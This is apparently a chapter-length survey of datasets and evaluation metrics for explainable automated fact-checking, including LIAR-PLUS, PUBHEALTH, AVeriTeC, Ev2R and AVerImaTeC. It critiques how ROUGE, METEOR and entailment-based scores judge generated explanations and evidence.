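The team also trained BERT on the human explanations, and it then labelled 99.29% of test claims correctly. They took this as a sign of high-quality explanations. The result shows that the explanations are consistent with their labels, but BERT would do just as well if every explanation read only "This claim is refuted" or "This claim is supported". As in e-SNLI, the wording often reveals the label.

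These scores come from recurrent networks, BART and GPT-3.5, so they are out of date, but the datasets are still in use. Researchers now use e-SNLI mostly for short, well-understood examples to test methods, including the theorem provers above and experiments that change an input to see whether the explanation changes with it. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023, revised 2025), a doctoral thesis on misinformation, includes both e-FEVER and e-SNLI and has a chapter on predicting and explaining truthfulness together. EX-FEVER remains useful for its human-written paths across several articles, but anyone grading explanations against them needs to check the individual steps.

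## PolitiFact and PUBHEALTH: journalists' verdicts as reference explanations

Fact-checking journalists explain their labels as part of the job, so researchers can collect reference explanations without paying anyone to write them. A common source is PolitiFact, an American website that checks statements by politicians and other public figures. Each article discusses the evidence at length and usually ends with a short summary under a heading such as "Our ruling". PolitiFact gives each claim one of six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false ("barely true" in older datasets), false, or "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous). Unlike FEVER's labels, these are judgements about whether the claim is true.

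### LIAR-PLUS: the summary as input

Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan built LIAR-PLUS in 2018 by extracting these closing summaries for 12,836 PolitiFact claims. To predict labels more accurately, they gave the model the summary along with the claim. They first deleted any sentence that contained the label or a similar word, because a sentence like "We rate this claim False" would have revealed the label.

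Their model reached a macro-F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.27 for an earlier model that used only metadata about the claim. The F1 score for a label is high if the model finds most of the claims with that label and rarely gives it to other claims. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all the labels, and a perfect score is 1.

Deleting the label can still leave the judgement in the text, though. One claim in the dataset is that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969, which PolitiFact rated half true. The summary omits the rating but still says that calling the 1969 spill the last major one is "not factually correct".

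### Atanasova and colleagues: the summary as output

The system in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) reads the claim and the article without its closing summary, then produces both the label and an explanation. The explanation consists of four sentences copied from the article, because the journalists' summaries average four sentences.

The system works as follows:

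1. For each training claim, the researchers pick the four article sentences that together have the highest ROUGE-2 score (overlap in two-word phrases) against the journalist's summary. They call these the oracle sentences.
2. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, learns to estimate the probability that each sentence in an article is an oracle sentence.
3. For a new claim, the system returns the four sentences with the highest probabilities.
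4. Another output layer uses DistilBERT's reading of the same text to choose one of the six labels.

In the joint version, the two tasks share what they learn through a "cross-stitch" layer. If h_E stands for the features used to choose sentences and h_F for those used to choose the label, the layer replaces them with mixtures, in simplified form:

h̃_E = α_EE h_E + α_EF h_F
h̃_F = α_FE h_E + α_FF h_F

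If α_EF and α_FE were zero, the tasks would not share features at this layer. Training minimizes 0.9 · L_E + 0.1 · L_F, where L_E is the error on sentences and L_F is the error on labels. The researchers chose these weights by search and found that the best ones brought the two errors to about the same scale.

| What the model reads | What it learns to produce | Macro-F1 on labels |
|---|---|---|
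| Oracle sentences | Label | 0.300 |
| Article | Label | 0.313 |
| Article | Label and explanation | 0.323 |
| Journalist's summary | Label | 0.443 |

Learning to explain raised the label score by 0.01, which could easily be chance with 1,255 test claims. The journalist's summary made a much bigger difference. Most of its words also occur in the article, but the summary states a conclusion about the evidence. The oracle sentences, which were selected to resemble the summary as closely as possible, lose that conclusion and were the least useful text for predicting the label.

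### Ranking the explanations

Atanasova and colleagues scored the explanations with ROUGE and then asked three annotators to rank them. For each of 40 claims, the annotators saw the journalist's summary and the explanations from the separately and jointly trained models, in random order and without knowing the source of each. They ranked the three texts from 1 (best) to 3 on each criterion and could give ties. The mean average rank is taken over all claims and annotators, so lower is better.

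| Explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Coverage | Non-redundancy | Non-contradiction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four sentences of the article | 28.11 | 6.96 | – | – | – | – |
| Trained separately | 35.70 | 13.51 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 2.03 |
| Trained jointly | 35.13 | 12.90 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.90 |
| Oracle sentences | 43.57 | 22.23 | – | – | – | – |
| Journalist's summary | – | – | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.58 |

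Coverage means that the explanation includes the important points. Non-redundancy means that it doesn't repeat itself or wander off the subject. Non-contradiction means that it doesn't contradict the claim or the fact-check.

The separately trained model scores slightly higher on ROUGE, but the annotators preferred the jointly trained one for coverage and overall quality. All three preferred it for coverage, while one preferred the separately trained model overall. Their agreement on individual rankings was poor. Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.32 for overall quality, 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for non-redundancy and −0.1 for non-contradiction. The coverage result is still fairly believable because all three annotators preferred the same model, but the non-contradiction results are close to meaningless.

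One example shows that ROUGE can give the worse explanation a higher score. Senator Marco Rubio, then a candidate, claimed that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The reference explanation contains only a question about how accurate his numbers were and a restatement of the claim, so it gives no reason for the label. The separately trained model's explanation also mostly repeats the claim, but it gets a higher ROUGE score than the jointly trained model's, which includes the relevant figure of 699,924 cancelled trials, slightly more than half.

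References this poor may not be rare. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, found that some LIAR-PLUS "summaries" are just the last five sentences of an article that had no separate summary. They dropped these as too poor to use. Their cleaned version, LIAR++, has 6,451 claims, about half the original number.

### Guessing the label from the explanation

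In a separate test of informativeness, Atanasova and colleagues gave people a claim and one explanation. They could answer that the claim was true, that it was false, or that the explanation didn't contain enough information. Two people judged each explanation.

| Result | Journalist's summary | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the right label | 40.3% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
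| Both chose the wrong label | 6.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Both found too little information | 6.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| They disagreed | 46.8% | 40.0% | 42.5% |

The jointly trained model did better again, although the percentages correspond to only 24 and 19 explanations out of 80. People's poor results with the journalists' own summaries are more surprising. Having only two answers to choose from may be part of the reason, since a half-true claim fits neither. But offering all six labels didn't help, and both people then chose the right one for only 20.8% of the journalists' summaries.

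The test compares people's guesses with PolitiFact's label, not with the model's. The jointly trained model's macro-F1 was only 0.323, so the two labels must often have differed. If PolitiFact rated a claim "false", an explanation that led both readers to guess "false" would count as a success even if the model had labelled the claim "mostly true".

The test doesn't measure faithfulness either. The part of the model that predicts the label reads the whole article, so it may rely on sentences that never appear in the explanation. The explanations are grounded in the article in the narrow sense that every sentence comes from it, but a sentence can mislead out of context.

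Copied sentences also read badly together. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021) tried to fix this by correcting the grammar of the selected sentences and paraphrasing them. Language models that wrote their own text weren't yet a clear improvement. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment on LIAR-PLUS in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did worse than a method that only selected sentences.

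### PUBHEALTH: health claims from eight websites

Kotonya and Toni (2020) built the PUBHEALTH dataset to pair claims that need expert knowledge with explanations that non-experts can follow. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* describes how they collected 39,301 claims from five fact-checking sites, two news agencies and Health News Review, a site that rates health journalism. They kept the claims that used enough terms from a health vocabulary, and stored each one with its article and a shorter text to serve as the explanation. The resulting dataset has 11,832 claims.

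The websites used 141 different labels, which Kotonya and Toni reduced to four: 6,176 claims are true, 3,570 false, 1,738 a mixture and 348 unproven. (They print lower totals for the last two, but their counts for the separate websites add up to these.)

Many of the explanations don't explain why a claim received its label. The 4,103 claims from the Associated Press and Reuters are news headlines, which Kotonya and Toni assumed to be true because the sources are reputable. The explanation for each is the first paragraph of the story. For the headline "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths", that paragraph reports that a man who said he had lost his wife and a son urged lawmakers to act on unsafe drugs. This adds detail but gives no reason to believe the headline. These headlines make up two thirds of the true claims, so a model could learn to label anything that sounds like a headline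 as true.

Another 2,403 claims come from Health News Review, where the label depends on a star rating. Zero to two stars became "false", three became "mixture", and four or five became "true". The explanation summarizes a judgement of reliability, which isn't quite the same as a judgement of truth. Health News Review and the news agencies together supply 55% of the dataset. Kotonya and Toni acknowledge that they did not control what the original texts were for.

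The fact-checking sites provide better material. One false claim is that a Harvard study found that watching *Peppa Pig* raises a child's risk of autism. The explanation is that neither the study nor its supposed author exists.

Kotonya and Toni trained separate models for labels and explanations. The label model picks the five article sentences most similar to the claim and classifies the claim from those. The best version used SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers, and got 69.7% of labels right. The explanation model writes a new summary of the article. Kotonya and Toni trained one version of this model on articles about other subjects and another on PUBHEALTH.

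| Explanation | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 29.01 |
| Model trained on other subjects | 31.42 |
| Model trained on PUBHEALTH | 32.30 |
| Best-matching article sentences | 39.24 |

Training on health claims improved scores by less than a point, and it didn't help at all in the example that Kotonya and Toni print. The claim there is that under Obamacare, Medicare covers hospital care for patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician admits them. The model trained on other subjects produced a correct explanation, that nothing in the law requires this. The PUBHEALTH model produced a statement about paying a deductible, followed by "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage."

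### Three coherence properties

Kotonya and Toni did not think ROUGE could measure the quality of explanations from such different sources, so they defined three properties that people or an entailment model could check. Let E be an explanation with sentences e₁, …, e_N, and let C be the claim. ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", and ¬ means "not".

The paper's worked example is a claim that a list of chemicals, laid out like a food label, accurately shows what is in a banana. The claim is true, and its one-sentence explanation passes all three tests. The paper uses only diagrams to illustrate failures, but small changes to the banana explanation can produce each kind of failure.

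| Property | Condition | An explanation that passes | A sentence that makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong global coherence: every sentence entails the claim | ∀eᵢ ∈ E, eᵢ ⊨ C | "The list accurately shows the chemicals in a banana." | "A chemistry teacher made the list." |
| Weak global coherence: no sentence contradicts the claim | ∀eᵢ ∈ E, eᵢ ⊭ ¬C | "The list accurately shows the chemicals in a banana. A chemistry teacher made it." | "The list includes a chemical that bananas do not contain." |
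| Local coherence: no two sentences contradict each other | ∀eᵢ, eⱼ ∈ E, eᵢ ⊭ ¬eⱼ | The same two sentences | "No teacher had any part in making the list." |

Strong global coherence is an odd requirement. The original explanation also mentions the teacher, but in the same sentence as the statement about accuracy. Splitting that sentence in two would make the explanation fail without changing its content. An explanation that only repeats the claim word for word always passes.

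False claims are a bigger problem, because a good explanation of why a claim is false should contradict it. The reference explanation for the Medicare claim denies it, so by these definitions it fails both global properties. Kotonya and Toni therefore treat the contradiction as neutral when the label is "false". Such an explanation can then satisfy weak coherence but not strong coherence, which still requires each sentence to entail the claim.

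None of the three conditions involves the evidence, either. An explanation that cites a made-up study to support a true claim can satisfy them all, so coherence does not show that an explanation is grounded in the evidence.

### Did the entailment models agree with people?

Five annotators judged the explanations of 25 claims, and three entailment models evaluated the explanations of all 1,183 claims in the test set. The table gives the share of explanations that passed. Its entailment figures come from RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI.

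| Explanations | Judge | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' | People | 76.8% | 98.4% | 65.6% |
| Journalists' | Entailment model | 2.7% | 87.5% | 54.8% |
| Model trained on other subjects | People | 53.6% | 88.8% | 58.1% |
| Model trained on other subjects | Entailment model | 0.7% | 84.6% | 50.2% |
| Model trained on PUBHEALTH | People | 60.4% | 76.8% | 59.3% |
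| Model trained on PUBHEALTH | Entailment model | 2.5% | 84.0% | 62.4% |

The human and model results for strong coherence differ widely, probably because they measure different things. The annotators judged whether an explanation was relevant to the claim, which is a much easier standard to meet than requiring every sentence to entail the claim.

Kotonya and Toni conclude that entailment models are a reliable substitute for people on the other two properties, although they say a larger human study would have to confirm this. The evidence is weak because the comparison doesn't test agreement on individual explanations, and judges with similar pass rates may have passed different ones.

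The entailment models' scores are also misleading about which explanations are better. Human ratings showed a 22-point gap in weak coherence between the journalists' explanations and those of the PUBHEALTH model. With RoBERTa, the gap was less than four points, and the other two entailment models scored the PUBHEALTH model slightly higher than the journalists. For local coherence, all three gave the PUBHEALTH model the highest score, while people rated the journalists highest.

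The human judgements aren't a firm standard, though. On yes-or-no questions about the journalists' explanations, the annotators agreed 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. They also judged that about a third of those explanations contradicted themselves. Perhaps some annotators were reacting to the common "What's true" and "What's false" format, which contrasts two statements that are consistent with each other.

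### Does the article give away the answer?

By the time journalists write a fact-check article, they have found the sources, discarded the irrelevant ones and decided what the rest mean. A system that summarizes the article can produce a good explanation without doing any of this. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) calls the setup unrealistic because a new claim has no such article.

It also makes a benchmark score hard to interpret, even if the researchers remove the closing summary. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes a set of 3,000 PolitiFact claims in which the "evidence" sometimes included the definition of the label, a strong hint about it or the label itself. The 2020 models often failed to work out the label even when given the article, but a stronger model would make better use of such hints, so its high score might show only that it is good at reading.

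Some later work gives the system the label. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), language models received the claim, the label and extracted evidence, and wrote explanations that an LLM judge scored at roughly 86 to 95 for coherence, correctness and completeness. These scores do not measure whether the models could have found the label themselves.

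Russo and colleagues accept that their experiments assume a finished article, but they argue that summarizing one is still useful. Few people on social media follow a link to a long fact-check, so a short version could help both fact-checkers and ordinary users who argue against false claims.

They tested 960 combinations of sentence selection, language model, training and text generation on LIAR++ and on 1,838 claims from Full Fact, a British fact-checking site. The best approach selected the article sentences most similar to the claim, then had a language model, which was also given the claim, rewrite them. On LIAR++, rewriting the selected sentences raised ROUGE-1 from 0.393 to 0.476.

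Rewriting can supply a reason that the copied sentences lack. For example, one claim was that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths in the UK. The copied sentences repeat the claim and add that there had been just over 1,470 deaths following a vaccination, which seems to confirm it. Both versions are grounded in the article, but only the rewritten one explains that a death reported after a vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it.

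Russo and colleagues also found that repeating the claim raises an explanation's ROUGE score, because PolitiFact summaries usually restate the claim in their first sentence. On average, about 71% of a claim's words appear in its LIAR++ summary, and this falls to 39% when that sentence is removed. A system could therefore get a high ROUGE score without explaining anything, by writing only "It is not true that" followed by the claim.

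ROUGE also rewards matching a publication's house style. Russo and colleagues' best LIAR++ model scored 0.286 on Full Fact when trained on PolitiFact, compared with 0.355 when trained on Full Fact. They attribute the gap to style rather than worse explanations. PolitiFact's summaries are nearly four times as long as Full Fact's and end with a rating, and the model kept adding "We rate this claim True" to explanations for Full Fact, whose summaries don't include one. Models trained on LIAR++ also occasionally added the wrong rating, ending with "we rate this statement as false" when the statement was true.

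Another reason to keep using the articles is that false claims recur. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) extracts evidence from 13,106 PolitiFact articles, using their 49,718 links to locate the important sentences, so that a system can reuse it for later versions of a claim. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models summaries of relevant PolitiFact fact-checks and concluded that models need this kind of help even if they can reason at length and search the web. This is a good reason to give a working system access to old fact-checks, but it doesn't make them suitable evidence for testing whether a system can check a new claim.

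### Explaining from retrieved evidence

JustiLM, a system by Zeng and Gao, writes its explanation from retrieved documents. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, it uses the fact-check article only as extra guidance during training, so it doesn't need one for a new claim. To test it, Zeng and Gao built ExClaim, using the concluding paragraphs of articles in an existing dataset, WatClaimCheck, as reference explanations. ExClaim later became the test data for a CheckThat! 2026 task in which systems write whole fact-checking articles.

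This removes the article from the input, but the reference explanation used for scoring still reflects everything the journalist found. If the retrieved documents lack one of those facts, a grounded explanation has to leave it out and loses overlap with the reference, while a system that guesses the fact correctly gains some.

*End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022) had already generated explanations from retrieved text and compared them with explanations generated from correct evidence and correct labels. Retrieval affected the explanation scores more than the choice of label did. As with EX-FEVER, the few words that express the label hardly affect such scores.

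In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues used neither the article nor the reference explanation. They collected 17,856 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to January 2024 and tested Llama 3 models of several sizes without further training. Each model wrote a step-by-step analysis, chose a label and then gave a short explanation, both with and without the top ten results of a web search. To keep the answer out of the evidence, the researchers excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any result containing words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk".

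They graded the output with TIGERScore, a language model trained to find errors in text without a reference. It deducts between 0.5 and 5 points for each error, so a perfect text scores 0. They merged "pants on fire" with "false" to get five labels, then combined these further into three and two. The largest and newest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, did best:

| Number of labels | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | TIGERScore without search | TIGERScore with search |
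|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 35.7% | 40.5% | −2.36 | −1.69 |
| Three | 55.6% | 58.9% | −2.38 | −1.88 |
| Two | 70.7% | 73.4% | −2.30 | −1.74 |

Searching improved both labels and explanations at every model size. The results reported by Sahitaj and colleagues don't support their suggestion that larger models benefit more. With five labels, TIGERScore improved by 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.68 for the largest and newest model, while accuracy rose by 4.8 points for both.

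The filters did not exclude every answer. A June 2017 *New York Times* editorial claimed that a map circulated by Sarah Palin's political action committee had incited the shooting of Representative Gabby Giffords. The search returned an August 2017 article reporting that the *Times* had issued a correction because no such link was established. The model's explanation is good, but it relies on this correction, so someone checking the editorial on the day it appeared could not have written it. The models may also have learned some answers in training, since their training data runs to December 2023 and could include PolitiFact's articles.

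The TIGERScores hardly change with the number of labels, and the differences were not statistically significant. Yet with search, the model chose the wrong label for about 60% of claims when it had five options and 27% when it had two. Many of the extra errors were probably near misses, such as "half true" instead of "mostly true", where most of the explanation could still be right. But the averages combine explanations of right and wrong labels, and the study reports no human ratings to compare them with. A good TIGERScore is therefore weak evidence that the explanation supports the right label.

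## AVeriTeC and AVerImaTeC: labels that count only with good evidence

A reference explanation taken from a fact-check article can contain facts that a system's own search would never find. To avoid this, Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked people who had not seen the article to write the explanations for AVeriTeC, their 2023 dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The evidence for each claim is a short list of questions and answers, which annotators put together as follows:

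1. One annotator extracts the claim from a fact-check article and adds any missing context. "We have 21 million unemployed", for example, needs a country and a date.
2. A second annotator turns the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answers them from web pages and chooses a provisional label. The search tool shows only pages published before the claim, and the fact-check article itself does not count as evidence.
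3. A third annotator sees only the claim and the question-answer pairs, chooses a label and writes the explanation, which the dataset calls a justification.
4. If the two labels differ, new annotators repeat steps 2 and 3. If they still differ, the researchers discard the claim.

The third step also tests the evidence, because someone must reach the same label using only that evidence. About a quarter of the claims needed a second round. Despite the date filter, about 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim.

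AVeriTeC has the usual three labels and a fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and for true claims that mislead by leaving something out. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell between 2007 and 2017 but rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The dataset includes explanations partly because the label alone doesn't show what such a claim leaves out, and good practice among fact-checkers is to say why it misleads.

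Explanations can also include reasoning that goes beyond the retrieved text. Suppose the claim is that 50% of a population group had received a vaccine by 1 February, and the evidence gives a figure of 33% for 31 January. The explanation may be that a rise to 50% in one day is unlikely. The evidence has no figure for 1 February, so it doesn't strictly contradict the claim, and the last step relies on common sense. Schlichtkrull and colleagues deliberately allow this kind of reasoning, which makes the explanations closer to how fact-checkers reason but harder to grade. A theorem prover would reject this argument unless someone added a premise about how fast people can be vaccinated, and an entailment model might label it neutral.

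### A cutoff for evidence

The FEVER score checks whether a system returned particular Wikipedia sentences. On the open web, the same fact appears on many pages in different words, so AVeriTeC instead measures how similar the returned evidence is to the reference evidence. Its original measure, Hungarian METEOR, calculates the METEOR word-overlap score for every combination of a returned and a reference question-answer pair. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total:

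u = (1/|E|) · max Σ METEOR(ê, e)

E is the set of reference pairs, and ê is the returned pair matched to reference pair e. Only the first ten returned pairs count. If a claim has two reference pairs and their best matches score 0.5 and 0.3, u is 0.40. If the system returns nothing for the second pair, u falls to 0.25.

The main score, called the AVeriTeC score, gives credit for a right label only if u reaches a cutoff λ:

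AVeriTeC score = (1/N) · Σ I(uᵢ ≥ λ) · I(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

N is the number of claims, ŷᵢ is the system's label for claim i, and yᵢ is the correct label. I(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend λ = 0.25. They also scored each explanation by its METEOR overlap with the reference explanation, setting the score to 0 if the evidence did not meet the cutoff.

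Suppose a system checks three claims with these results:

| Claim | Evidence score u | Label | Explanation's METEOR score | Credit for label | Credit for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Right | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | Right | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Wrong | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Average | | | | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Label accuracy is two thirds, but the AVeriTeC score is one third because the second claim's evidence is too poor. The third claim has the wrong label but gets the most credit for its explanation, because only the evidence has to pass for an explanation to earn credit.

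ChatGPT correctly answered "supported" for the claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. As evidence, however, it cited an invented US Department of Agriculture statement that gave the vitamin A figure as 338%. A conditional score can withhold credit in such cases if the invented evidence differs enough from the reference. But the score never compares the evidence with the web page that the system cites, so invented evidence worded closely enough to the reference would pass.

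Good evidence can also score below the cutoff. When a second group of annotators collected evidence for 100 of the claims, their question-answer pairs averaged only 0.22 against the first group's. Often the two groups had used different sources for the same label or worded equivalent questions differently. Schlichtkrull and colleagues still recommend a cutoff of 0.25 because, in borderline cases, a system must produce all the important information to reach it but has some room for paraphrase and partial evidence. They add that their baseline system's low scores were caused much more often by wrong evidence than by different wording. That may be true of a weak system, but a better one will find more valid alternatives, and these also lower the score.

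In the baseline, BART generated explanations from the claim and the evidence. Its input did not include the label, which a separate BERT model had chosen, so an explanation can contradict that label and can't show how BERT chose it. Adding the label to BART's input did not improve the explanation score. BART's explanations scored 0.28 with the reference evidence and 0.07, after the cutoff, with evidence that the system had found itself, so most of the loss came from retrieval.

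METEOR also penalized longer explanations. Schlichtkrull and colleagues read the explanations that another model, Vicuna, wrote for 20 claims and thought they were very good. Vicuna still scored 0.25, lower than BART, apparently because its explanations averaged 36 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 21 in the references.

### Human ratings of the evidence in 2024

The first AVeriTeC shared task, held in 2024, was a competition in which teams built systems for the same test. The organisers added 1,215 newer claims to the test set and stopped asking for explanations, so teams submitted only evidence and labels. The organisers also supplied a "knowledge store" of web pages for each claim, because a paid search engine would have been too expensive for many teams. Of the 21 teams, 18 beat the baseline's score of 0.11, and the winner scored 0.63.

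Members of 13 teams then rated samples of the submitted evidence from 1 to 5, which produced 278 usable sets of ratings. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared these with Hungarian METEOR, the measure that decided whether a correct label counted. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across individual claims, the measure and the ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.005 for coverage (how much of the reference evidence the system had found) and 0.008 for relevance to the claim.

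One claim was that a newly qualified teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. A system's evidence repeated those figures, while the reference evidence gave £21,588 and £23,720. The system's evidence still scored high because its wording was similar to the reference. The human rater also gave it full marks for coverage, so people can miss wrong numbers too.

The opposite happened with a claim that foreign journalists in China work in an open and free environment. One system's evidence described surveillance, harassment and violence. It led to the right conclusion and received the top rating for every quality, but scored low because it was much longer than the reference and worded differently.

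The score could also rise without any new evidence. When the organisers added two copies of every question-answer pair to the baseline's output, its evidence score rose by 2 points and its AVeriTeC score by half a point.

The organisers also checked whether the web pages that the systems cited supported their answers. An entailment model labelled about 80% of the answers neutral, perhaps because the pages were far longer than the texts it was trained on. The organisers then read 20 answers from each of the top four teams, choosing only answers that the model had labelled neutral or contradictory. The pages supported 20, 19, 17 and 12 of them. Most of these labels were therefore wrong, though the fourth team did have a problem with unsupported answers.

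### Ev2R: comparing facts instead of words

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, propose an evidence score that combines an LLM judge with an entailment model:

1. The judge splits the retrieved evidence and the reference evidence into atomic facts, each written as a separate sentence.
2. It decides whether the reference evidence supports each retrieved fact. The share of supported facts is the precision, P.
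3. It decides whether the retrieved evidence supports each reference fact. This share is the recall, R, which measures coverage.
4. The scorer combines the two as F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).
5. An entailment model fine-tuned on fact-verification data reads the claim and the retrieved evidence and estimates the probability, p, of the correct label.
6. The final score is 0.5 · F₁ + 0.5 · p.

The fifth step gives credit for valid evidence that differs from the reference. For example, one claim is that Nigeria receives the fifth-largest amount of money sent home by people living abroad. The reference evidence ranks Nigeria seventh and lists the top five countries, while one system found a source that ranks it sixth. Both refute the claim, but the system's evidence supports none of the reference facts, so its recall should be 0. The entailment model can still identify the sixth-place ranking as refuting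 the claim and raise the score to at most 0.5.

Akhtar and colleagues tested the parts of Ev2R on the 278 ratings from the shared task. They compared the scores with coverage and "verdict agreement", which is whether the retrieved evidence leads to the same label as the reference evidence. The Ev2R results below use GPT-4o as the judge, and all figures are Spearman correlations.

| Evidence score | Coverage | Verdict agreement |
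|---|---|---|
| Hungarian METEOR | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary METEOR | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Ev2R, recall only | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Ev2R, entailment model only | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Ev2R, full score | 0.32 | 0.50 |

All three versions of Ev2R do better than word matching, but none correlates strongly with coverage. The entailment model alone does nearly as well as the full score. It has an advantage on verdict agreement because it receives the correct label and estimates how well the evidence supports it, which is almost what the raters judged. Ordinary METEOR also does much better than Hungarian METEOR, so word overlap was only part of the earlier problem.

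In another set of tests, Akhtar and colleagues altered evidence automatically and measured how much each score changed. A score works well if it falls when a change damages the meaning and otherwise stays about the same.

| Change to the evidence | Should the score fall? | METEOR | ROUGE | Ev2R recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove substantial parts | Yes | −30.6% | −53.2% | −59.5% |
| Put all the words in random order | Yes | −32.3% | −89.9% | −6.0% |
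| Replace words with synonyms | No | −8.2% | −36.6% | −11.3% |
| Write numerals as words | No | −8.3% | −10.2% | 0% |
| Repeat sentences | No | −26.2% | −46.5% | −0.1% |
| Insert an unrelated sentence | No | −31.8% | −31.8% | −2.2% |

Ev2R's recall falls appropriately when evidence is missing and mostly stays stable under harmless changes. But putting the words in random order, which makes the evidence unreadable, lowers recall by only 6%, probably because GPT-4o can recover the original facts from the jumbled words. Akhtar and colleagues describe Ev2R as robust both to changes that preserve the meaning and to changes that alter it, but a small drop is a failure when the meaning changes.

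None of these tests replaces a correct number with a wrong one, as in the teachers' salary example. The closest test uses VitaminC, a dataset in which two pieces of evidence can differ in only one detail and lead to opposite labels. On VitaminC, the correlation between recall and verdict agreement was only 0.23 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.03 for METEOR.

### Only recall reaches the competition

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) replaced Hungarian METEOR with Ev2R but used only its recall, to avoid penalizing systems for adding useful background. But using recall alone also removes the entailment model, which was designed to credit different but valid evidence.

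Their own argument against METEOR also partly applies to comparing facts. To establish how much alcohol South Africa consumes relative to other countries, one annotator might find that it ranked ninth of 53 African countries, and another that the average person drinks 7.1 litres. Both can be valid steps, but METEOR may give the second a low score because it shares few words with the first. A strict judge of recall that ignores differences in wording should also give it a low score, because neither fact supports the other.

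The 2025 competition limited systems to openly available models, a single graphics processor and an average of one minute per claim. The winner scored 0.332 and the baseline 0.202. The previous year's winner scored 0.63, but the claims, the evidence measure and the computing limits had all changed, so the two scores can't show whether systems got worse.

Explanations again had no score of their own, but they were used in training. The baseline used a language model trained to write an explanation and a label together. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second, with a score of 0.271. The team also used the annotators' explanations when training its model to predict labels.

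Yoon and colleagues found that the way evidence is presented still affects its score. On the development set, their system retrieved ten documents per claim and had an Ev2R recall of 0.522. Summarizing each document lowered recall to 0.487, and rewriting the summaries as direct answers to questions raised it to 0.556, although the system retrieved no new documents. Rewriting may make the relevant facts easier for the judge to recognize, or the language model may add information from its training data when it writes the answers.

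### AVerImaTeC: claims with images

*AVERIMATEC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the same method to 1,297 real claims that combine text with one or more images. The evidence still consists of questions and answers, but some refer to images. An annotator who has not read the fact-check article still writes the explanation.

One claim comes from a Facebook post with a photograph and the text "Kamala Harris with her parents and she is not a black American." According to the evidence, the photograph was taken in 2016, Harris's mother died in 2009, and the other people pictured are two supporters at a gala. In the explanation, the annotator infers from the two dates that Harris can't have been with both parents. No retrieved page needs to contain that conclusion. The annotator also supplies the conclusion in the vaccination example, but the inference here is much safer.

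In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) again asked teams to submit explanations. The main score, called the AVerImaTeC score, is conditional like the earlier one and counts a correct label only if Ev2R's recall reaches 0.3. The judge is Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. If a piece of reference evidence includes an image, the judge first compares the texts, then rates the similarity of the images from 0 to 10. A rating below 8 cancels the match.

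The cutoff is fairly easy to pass. Test claims have about three reference question-answer pairs on average, and finding one of three gives a recall of 0.33. A system can therefore get full credit for a label without finding most of the evidence the annotators used.

All six teams in the final phase beat the baseline:

| System | Evidence score | Justification score | AVerImaTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
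| HUMANE | 0.5358 | 0.5557 | 0.5455 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.4629 | 0.4331 | 0.5369 |
| AIC CTU | 0.3251 | 0.3043 | 0.3466 |
| XxP | 0.2703 | 0.1980 | 0.2557 |
| REVEAL | 0.2771 | 0.1348 | 0.2358 |
| fv | 0.1626 | 0.1306 | 0.1591 |
| Baseline | 0.1707 | 0.1322 | 0.1136 |

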